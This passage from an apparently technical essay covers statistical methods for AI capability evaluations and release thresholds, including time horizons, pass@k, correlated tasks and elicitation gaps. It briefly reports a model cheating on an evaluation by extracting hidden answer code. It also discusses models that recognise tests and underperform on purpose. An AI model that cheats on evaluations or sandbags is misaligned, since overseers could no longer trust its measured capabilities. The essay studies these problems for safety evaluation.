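The research group Epoch AI applies this approach to AI progress as a whole. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks and puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A model needs results on only some of the benchmarks to get a score, which is useful because developers rarely run the same set and old benchmarks saturate.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A developer can use such a trend as a prior for the score of an untested model. Over six months, the score would rise by about seven points at the faster rate and three at the slower one, so a developer that had relied on the slower trend would have underestimated the gain.

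Epoch AI also publishes 90 per cent intervals, which allow a rough estimate of the probability that a model crosses a hypothetical threshold of 145 points (not one Epoch AI uses). OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). If we treat the intervals as bell curves, the crossing probability is 1 per cent or less for o1, about 40 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 98 per cent for o3. A release rule based only on the scores would have passed both o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

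It is hard to say what 145 points would mean. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can include so many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside unit, and that this makes it harder to interpret. A general index can also miss a model that is unusually strong in one dangerous field.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

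When a developer is deciding whether to deploy a new model, the index is probably most useful for judging whether that model is stronger overall than one the developer has already cleared. Anthropic used a version that combined internal and external benchmarks in its safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### METR's time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

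METR gives its scale an outside unit by using human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the AI system's 50 per cent time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of h is the ability and the logarithm of t is the difficulty. The horizon for any other reliability p is

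h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. On tasks that take a skilled person four hours, the fitted curve gives it a success rate of about 66 per cent. If those are the dangerous tasks, Opus 4.6 easily passes a threshold set at 50 per cent reliability but falls well short of one set at 80 per cent.

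The right reliability level depends on the threat. An attacker who can check the result and try again may accept 50 per cent reliability or much less, whereas one whose first failure raises an alarm needs a far more reliable tool. Extending the formula to higher reliability levels would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 18 minutes for 90 per cent and 20 seconds for 99 per cent, although METR's data are too thin to support the last figure.

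Human professionals don't always succeed either, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success rate with a human baseline. It defines the horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which an AI system is still more reliable than people. By that definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 per cent horizon over the same period.

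The choice of reliability can appear to change the ranking of models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives figures collected when GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 ranked first at both levels, with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Among earlier models, Grok 4 led at 50 per cent, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 led at 80 per cent. This reversal may be noise. METR later found that a single β shared by all models predicted unseen task families better than separate values did, and with a shared β the ranking is the same at every reliability.

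At a model's 50 per cent horizon, its chance of success on an individual task can also be far from 50 per cent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a gate that depends on one particular task, the model's result on that task would be more informative than its horizon.

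METR's estimates became much less certain as models approached the end of its task suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If the threshold were 24 hours, the central estimate of 12 hours would be only half of it, but there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance that the model had crossed it. This assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, wider above the central estimate than below it.

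That interval accounts for chance in the selection of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not for the choice of curve. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well.

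In one of METR's checks, the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and with few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crossed 50 per cent at a longer task length. A developer could therefore see a model's 50 per cent horizon fall after the model had improved.

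The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any model's position on it, but a release gate with a fixed threshold depends on that position.

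Cheating makes even the raw results uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, if a model's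 horizon is half the threshold today, a successor would reach the threshold in under four months.

### Doubt about the line itself

All these calculations take the test threshold as given, and the main weakness of a crossing probability is that this threshold may be set in the wrong place. In the 20-task example, 19 per cent is the probability that the model's true success rate on such tasks is above 50 per cent. For it also to be the probability that the model is dangerous, danger must begin at exactly that rate.

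Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask before trusting a scale like METR's. The first is whether the tasks are representative, so that an AI system that solves them is capable in the sense that matters. They assume the answer is yes and study narrower questions about human time and difficulty. Their assumption is reasonable for a paper on statistics, but anyone who uses such a scale as a deployment gate has to test it.

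Evidence from AI research work suggests the gap can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale, derived from ECI scores, with data on how agents perform inside AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor of 33 held generally, a 30-hour horizon on the benchmark would correspond to less than an hour of real research work.

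The comparison is rough because some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible for anyone, and because work at an AI company is very different from an attack. Still, errors far smaller than a factor of 33 could reverse a release decision. Estimates can also be too low, when testers put less effort into a model than its users will.

Evaluators sometimes express the probability of crossing a threshold in words. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It based this judgement partly on test scores and partly on information from Anthropic. But if a release rule tolerates a probability of only 5 per cent, whoever applies it needs to know whether "unlikely" means 3 per cent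 or 30.

Evaluators can instead assign probabilities to several possible thresholds. For the model that solved eight of 20 tasks, they might think there is a 50 per cent chance that danger begins at a success rate of 50 per cent, a 25 per cent chance that it begins at 30 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance that it begins at 70 per cent. With a uniform prior, the probability that the model is over the threshold is 19 per cent if the threshold is 50 per cent, 85 per cent if it is 30 per cent, and under 1 per cent if it is 70 per cent. The weighted average is 31 per cent, which is more than half as high again as the 19 per cent for a fixed threshold of 50 per cent, even though the uncertainty is evenly balanced around that threshold.

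More testing of the same kind barely lowers the crossing probability when the line is uncertain. If the model solves 80 of 200 tasks, the probability falls to 0.2 per cent with a fixed line, but only to 25 per cent with the uncertain line. By then the evaluators are almost sure that the success rate is near 40 per cent, but they still see a 25 per cent chance that 40 per cent is already dangerous. To lower that chance, they would need evidence about where the line is, such as an uplift study in which people had the help of a model with a known success rate on the same tasks.

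## Allowing for more effort than the test used

A crossing probability can account for uncertainty about where danger begins, but it is still based on how the model performed under test conditions. Someone who wants to misuse the model can make more attempts than the evaluators did, let it work for longer or give it better tools. As long as the model's successes are genuine, its test result is therefore a lower bound on what that person may get out of it. Both the mean score and the crossing probability need a correction, and its size depends on the kind of extra effort.

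### Many attempts at the same task

The simplest extra effort is to try again, which is what pass@k allows for. If evaluators have made n attempts at a task and seen s successes, their estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 78 per cent. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

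This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out at the true value over many repetitions of the test. But it needs at least k attempts at each task, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The shortcut of putting the task's observed success rate into the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives an estimate that is too low on average. For the same ten attempts, it gives 67 per cent. If all ten attempts fail, it gives a zero chance of success for any number of further attempts.

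Putting the mean score of a whole test into that formula causes the opposite error, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) explains. Suppose two models each have a mean score of 1 per cent. Model C succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts at every task, while Model D always solves 1 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 100 independent attempts at each task, C solves 63 per cent of the tasks and D still solves 1 per cent. The formula gives 63 per cent for both, which is far too high for D.

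Running each task once won't distinguish these models, because each will solve about two of 200 tasks. If evaluators run each task ten times, each model will succeed about 20 times, but C's successes will be spread over about 19 tasks, while D's will all be on the same two.

To correct a crossing probability for repeated attempts, evaluators can lower the threshold. Suppose danger begins when a user has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task. A user with 100 independent attempts reaches that chance with a model that succeeds on only 0.7 per cent of attempts. If a model fails 20 tasks, tried once each, a uniform prior gives a probability of about one in two million that its success rate is above 50 per cent, but 86 per cent that it is above 0.7 per cent. For a user with ten attempts, the threshold is 6.7 per cent and the crossing probability is 23 per cent. These corrections suit a model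 like C, but not one like D, for which extra attempts change nothing and the probability stays at one in two million.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed many repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each one, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as it should for independent attempts. The average over the whole set improved much more slowly and usually followed a power law:

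−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. The slowdown comes from a small share of tasks with very low success rates. If a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it will leave 9 per cent of tasks unsolved after ten attempts. A model that succeeds half the time at every task has the same mean score but will leave only 0.1 per cent unsolved. One model, Llama 3 8B, gave way faster than any power law predicts. It had no very hard prompts, and attackers got past its safeguards on every one within the attempts available.

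A forecast for many attempts therefore depends mostly on tasks with success rates near zero, and a short test gives little information about those. To address this, Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution, the family of curves used earlier as priors, to the success counts for all tasks together. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extends the idea to mixtures of such curves. The data covered 104 combinations of model and test, in mathematics and science, with 80 attempts per task. Using only ten of those attempts, the researchers estimated the average of pass@1 to pass@60 with a typical error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the shortcut. Estimates from very small tests remained imprecise: with five attempts at each of 30 mathematics tasks, the 95 per cent intervals were 25 to 30 points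 wide.

A malicious user may easily be able to afford a hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber tests in which each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The average attempt costs about $10, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) describes a "cost-of-pass", the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $10 an attempt, model C would cost $1,000 per success on any task. Model D would cost $10 per success on the few tasks it can do, and could not do the others at any price.

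### Successes too rare to observe

Suppose a dangerous task has four stages and a model completes each one a fifth of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 625 attempts, so 100 test attempts will probably all fail.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low rates. Their milestone method tests each stage separately. Evaluators start the model at each stage with the earlier stages already completed for it, then multiply the stages' success rates. In the example, 100 attempts at each stage would produce about 20 successes per stage, which is enough for a usable estimate.

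The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the model gets stuck. The model proposes N possible next actions, and an expert checks them from most to least probable and picks the first that would help. Each pick lowers the estimated chance of success, because the model needed the expert's help to choose. Picking the i-th action multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so picking the first halves it and picking the second divides it by six.

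*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods on multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. It compared the milestone estimates with the results of 100 complete runs. When a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent interval for just one task. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of ten tasks. A fixed list of milestones leaves out other routes to the same answer, which an attacker could use.

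Expert best-of-N's estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true success rates. Its penalty is so harsh that if a model's first suggestion is right at each of ten steps, the estimate is one in 1,024, even for a model that hardly ever fails.

Even a correct estimate for a single run does not show how the risk grows with more attempts. In the original tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in one task, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance that a complete run would succeed at less than one in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 40 failures to calculate how many attempts would keep the chance of completing the task below 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends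 the model back to the start, but only ten if the model keeps its progress, as an intruder with a foothold in a network might.

This is because the two risks grow at different rates as the number of attempts increases. With B attempts and the same small success rate p at each of k milestones, the chance of completing the task is about Bpᵏ if failures erase progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if they don't. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16.

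Both limits depend on the assumptions that the milestones are the only route and that the model does no better in real use than from the prepared states. Given what Højmark and colleagues found, the true limits could be lower.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the most successful requests in a test. Some wordings of a harmful request are more likely than others to get an answer. For each wording, they measured the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful output and converted p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

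The test of these forecasts used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

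The forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Even after multiplying every forecast by ten as a safety margin, a developer could have underestimated the risk in up to 28 per cent of cases. Real attackers also adapt their requests to the model's replies, whereas the requests in the study all came from the same source. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of one exact output, which is lower than the probability of getting a useful answer of any kind.

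### Longer runs and better tools

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and the best performance anyone could get from the model. Much of this gap can come from limited compute, because most tests stop the model after a fixed number of tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this for cyber tasks. The leading models had an 80 per cent time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A gate with a ten-hour threshold would pass these models on the smaller budget and stop them on the larger one. The compute a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In its earlier study, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

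Other tests respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic more compute on five tests outside cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from three kinds of extra effort. The first column compares the study's largest budget with the usual published one. The second compares a model's first answer with the best of its repeated answers in the same run. The third compares ten short runs with one long run on the same total budget.

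| Test | Larger budget | Repeated answers | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. A larger budget had little effect on the two software tests partly because their usual budgets, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, are already large. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

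The gains also depend on whether someone can check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and nine when it wasn't. Pass@k can therefore overstate what a user would achieve, because it counts a success even if the user wouldn't recognise it. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but a faulty laboratory protocol may look as good as a sound one until someone tries it.

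No single correction would suit all these tests. METR advises that one score at a reasonable budget is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that evaluators otherwise need a measure that accounts for spending. AISI treats a score that is still rising at the cut-off as a lower bound.

If evaluators can't test with the larger budget, they can extrapolate. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. A model that scores 20 per cent with 2.5 million tokens and 25 per cent with five million would, on that trend, score about 42 per cent with 50 million. If the gains shrink at larger budgets, this estimate will be too high.

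Evaluators should correct a crossing probability by raising the estimate of the model's ability and widening the uncertainty around it. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon on a small budget and the threshold is 24 hours. The evaluators expect a large budget to multiply the horizon by seven, as it did for AISI, and are 90 per cent sure that the factor lies between 3.5 and 14. Their best estimate is 14 hours, well below the threshold, but the crossing probability is still about 10 per cent if their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A gate that used only the best estimate would not account for that risk.

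A correction factor measured on old models may be too small for new ones. AISI estimated that, over the past year of releases, cyber horizons grew about 60 per cent faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra compute. But McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across several runs helped newer models less than older ones.

Compute is only one part of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their set-up simple, so a user with tools built for a particular task might do better still. METR (2024) advises evaluators to test the highest-performing version of a model and its tools, and to check that the model is not noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. If it is worse, the set-up is probably at fault.

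### Models that recognise a test

Some models have scored below their ability on tests they recognised. More attempts or a larger budget may not correct for this, because the model may underperform every time.

The effect on a crossing probability can be very large. Take again the model that fails 20 tasks out of 20, with a threshold of 50 per cent and a uniform prior. If it performed normally, the crossing probability is about one in two million. If the evaluators instead saw a 5 per cent chance, before the test, that the model would fail everything regardless of its ability, the crossing probability is 26 per cent.

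Under a uniform prior, a model that performs normally has only a one-in-21 chance of failing all 20 tasks. The failures are therefore evidence of underperformance and raise its probability from 5 per cent to just over half. If the model did underperform, the results are no evidence of its ability, and the evaluators are back at their original crossing probability of 50 per cent. Further failures would make underperformance more likely and so raise the overall crossing probability, which would reach 46 per cent after 200 failures out of 200.

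The answer is very different with the sceptical prior from the earlier example, which gave the model a 2 per cent chance of being over the threshold before testing. With the same 5 per cent suspicion of underperformance, 20 failures then give a crossing probability of less than 1 per cent. When evaluators can't rule out underperformance, their conclusion depends heavily on what they believed before the test. The mean score is zero in all these cases, so it doesn't reflect this problem.

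Underperformance also undermines the calculations for many attempts, which assume that failures don't share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, where a single hidden condition decides whether every attempt succeeds. If the condition holds 10 per cent of the time, multiplying the two success rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10 per cent.

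Evaluators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's performance in the suspect test. METR's comparison with earlier generations can provide some, since an unexplained drop in basic skills would be a warning. But a weak result on a few tasks is poor evidence of deliberate underperformance, because AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. Evaluators can also train the model further or search for prompts that bring out a hidden ability. Jones and colleagues caution that such searches can miss a behaviour altogether or turn up cases too rare to occur in practice.

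## Correlated success across tasks and thresholds

A model that deliberately underperforms fails every task for the same reason. Milder shared causes are common. For example, a model that handles one piece of software well tends to solve every task that uses it. Correlation between task results can leave the mean score unchanged, but it changes the probability of crossing a threshold. It also changes the chance that someone completes a whole chain of steps and the chance that a model crosses at least one of several thresholds.

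### Tasks from the same family

The usual standard error of a mean score assumes that each task supplies separate evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects it for tasks that come in families, using a method from the social sciences called the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) )

Here n is the number of tasks, x̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same family. If a model does well on some whole families and badly on others, the two brackets tend to have the same sign and their products increase the standard error. If results within families are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If results within each family always match, each family counts as a single observation.

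Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics problem in different languages. The last column of the table converts Miller's ratios into effective sample sizes, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
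|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of its effective sample size.

When every family has m tasks and every pair of tasks within a family has the same correlation ρ, the correction takes a simple form:

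design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The design effect is the square of the ratio in the table. For MGSM, with ten versions of each problem, it implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, the implied correlation is roughly 0.5, but the formula is less exact because DROP's families vary in size.

In the earlier example, a model solved eight of 20 tasks, which gave a 19 per cent probability that its true success rate was above 50 per cent. If the tasks form five families of four with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 tasks carry as much information as eight independent ones. The score of 40 per cent then counts as 3.2 successes and 4.8 failures. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(4.2, 5.8) and the crossing probability rises to about 30 per cent.

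The next table applies the same correlation to larger tests. The mean score is 40 per cent in every row.

| Tasks | Effective sample size | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent tasks | 20 | 19% |
| 5 families of 4 | 8 | 30% |
| 200 independent tasks | 200 | 0.2% |
| 50 families of 4 | 80 | 4% |
| 5 families of 40 | 10 | 28% |

Adding tasks to a test's existing families provides very little new information. At this correlation, five families can never provide more information than ten independent tasks, however many tasks each family contains. A developer that wants a lower crossing probability has to write new families, which is harder than writing variations on old tasks.

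Repeated runs of one task also form a family. In one of Miller's examples, the success rates of different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, which gives a correlation of one third between runs of the same task. Ten runs of each of 20 tasks then give 200 results, but these provide only as much information as about 50 independent results. More runs of the same tasks could not raise that number above 60.

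Correlation also weakens the evidence from an evaluation in which the AI model fails every task. If the tasks are independent, an evaluator needs 59 failures and no successes to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below 5 per cent. If the tasks come in families of four with a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to 116 under the statistical model described next. If the AI model always either passes or fails all the tasks in a family, the number is 236.

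### Estimating the correlation from the results

Evaluators rarely know the correlation in advance. A beta-binomial model estimates it together with the success rate. It gives each family its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

θ(family) ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Families differ widely when d is small and become nearly alike as d grows. The intra-cluster correlation is 1/(1 + d), which is 0.5 when d = 1. The number of successes in a family follows a beta-binomial distribution, so the tasks in a family all succeed or all fail more often than they would if they were independent.

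Bowyer and colleagues combine this with a uniform prior for θ and a prior for d under which the correlation is equally likely to be above or below 0.59. Their software draws many pairs of θ and d and gives the most weight to the pairs that best predict each family's results. In simulations of small tests with families, this was the only method they tried whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. Intervals from the clustered standard error were too narrow. The comparison favours the beta-binomial model because they also used it to generate the data.

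The clustered standard error is unreliable here because it depends heavily on how the successes fall across the five families. Suppose the eight successes in 20 came from two families that the model solved completely, while it solved nothing in the other three. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 22 percentage points, twice the ordinary 11. If the model instead solved two tasks in each of three families and one in each of the other two, the formula gives only six points. Assuming a bell curve around the score, the crossing probability is then just under 5 per cent, and a gate with a 5 per cent limit would release the model.

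But five families can easily have similar results by luck. A beta-binomial model that initially assigns equal probability to correlations of 0 and 0.5 gives a crossing probability of 27 per cent for the first pattern and about 20 per cent for the second. The gate would block the AI model's release in both cases.

Mandujano Reyes ran into a related problem in simulations, where software could estimate the clustering at zero when the results were weakly clustered. An evaluator with few families is therefore better off assuming some correlation, perhaps based on older models' results on the same tasks, than trusting an estimate of zero.

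Families can also belong to larger groups. UK AISI describes evaluation data as repeated runs within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains, and warns that common statistical practice often overlooks this structure. A hierarchical model extends the beta-binomial approach by giving each level its own variation.

Correlation helps when a developer compares a new model with an older one on the same tasks. If the two models' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their results on each task has half the variance it would have if the results were uncorrelated. Miller recommends comparing models by these task-level differences whenever practical.

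### A path to harm that needs every step

Suppose an attack has four steps and the model succeeds at each one 50 per cent of the time. If the successes are independent, the model completes the attack about 6 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds at all four steps or fails at all four, it completes the attack 50 per cent of the time. The step results alone can't tell an evaluator which figure is closer. For any number of steps k, the limits are

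max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(every step succeeds) ≤ the smallest p

The lower limit in the example is zero. To reach it, a model would have to do worse at some steps on exactly the attempts where it did better at others, which seems unlikely if the same skills help at every step.

When a shared cause affects success at every step, the chance of completing the whole attack is between 6 and 50 per cent. Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, and the model succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time against those targets and 20 per cent of the time against the rest. Each step still has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but the model completes the whole attack 21 per cent of the time, more than three times the figure for independent steps. An attacker who can recognise weak targets would have a 41 per cent chance of success against each of them.

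Uncertainty about the model's success rate has the same effect. Suppose each of the four steps has the success rate that the 20-task test was meant to measure. If the test tasks are independent, the posterior mean of that rate is 41 per cent, and raising it to the fourth power gives a 2.8 per cent chance of completing the attack. But the same unknown rate applies to all four steps, so evaluators should average the fourth power over the posterior, which gives 3.9 per cent. With the five families of four tasks, this average is 5.7 per cent. A developer that multiplies best estimates will therefore understate the risk, even if the steps are independent once the true rate is known.

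The upper limit can show that an attack is unlikely to succeed. If an attack can't proceed without one particular step, and the model succeeds at that step less than 2 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time, however correlated the steps are. This is a good reason to concentrate testing on bottlenecks. The argument fails if the user can complete the step without the model, buy the result or find a way round the step.

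The steps to include in the calculation depend on who is attacking. CSIS compares an actor's existing money, skills and materials to the rungs of a partly built ladder, with AI adding some of the missing ones. A novice may need the model for all four steps, while a well-equipped laboratory may need it for only one. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of success at each step, the laboratory's chance is 50 per cent whether or not the steps are correlated. The novice's chance is about 6 per cent if the steps are independent and 50 per cent if they are perfectly correlated.

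### Measuring steps in sequence

The milestone method measures each step with the earlier ones already completed, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. But its result depends on where each test starts.

Evaluators can start the model from a human-written solution to the earlier steps or, as Højmark and colleagues did, from a state that the model reached in one of its own successful runs. If an early choice by the model affects several later steps, using its own runs preserves that connection, while a human-written solution may remove it.

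An average success rate for each step isn't enough to support a guarantee about many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require the model's chance of success at the next step to stay below the tested rate, whatever happened in earlier steps. The hidden condition in their two-milestone example violates this requirement because one success makes the next more likely.

Long tasks provide some evidence about how steps combine. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50 per cent time horizon. On a task four times that length, it would succeed 6 per cent of the time, as with four independent steps. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this earlier hypothesis in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

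P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k = 1 means the failure rate is constant. For most AI agents k was about 0.6. At four times the horizon, this gives a success rate of 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a constant failure rate. At a quarter of the horizon, it gives 74 per cent, compared with 84, so assuming a constant failure rate overstates success on short tasks.

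Ord takes the lower k to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish this. Tasks that each have a constant failure rate produce the same curve if some are harder than others, for much the same reason that weak and strong defences raised the average in the attack example. The curve is even consistent with failure rates that rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish these explanations, under further assumptions.

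Either way, multiplying one average failure rate along a long task gives too low a success rate. But Zhao also found an effect in the opposite direction. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, he gave the same problem in a shorter and a longer version and compared accuracy on the steps they shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered that accuracy each time, and longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Success rates from steps tested separately may therefore be too high for the same steps inside a long attack, which could partly offset the effect of correlation. Evaluators need complete runs to measure both effects together.

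### Several thresholds, any one of which is enough

Developers usually set thresholds in several domains, and crossing any one of them calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose evaluators put the probability of crossing at 5 per cent for each of four thresholds: biology, chemistry, cyber and AI research. The average of the four is 5 per cent. The any-threshold probability is 18.5 per cent if the crossings are independent (1 − 0.95⁴), and 5 per cent if the model crosses all of them or none. It can't be more than 20 per cent, the sum of the four, which it reaches if the model can cross only one at a time. In general,

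the largest p ≤ P(at least one threshold crossed) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₖ)

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the new model is much stronger than expected. If it is, it crosses each threshold with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it crosses each with probability 1/90. Within each case, the crossings are independent. The probability for any one threshold is still 5 per cent:

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.05

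The any-threshold probability is

0.1 × (1 − 0.6⁴) + 0.9 × (1 − (89/90)⁴) = 0.126

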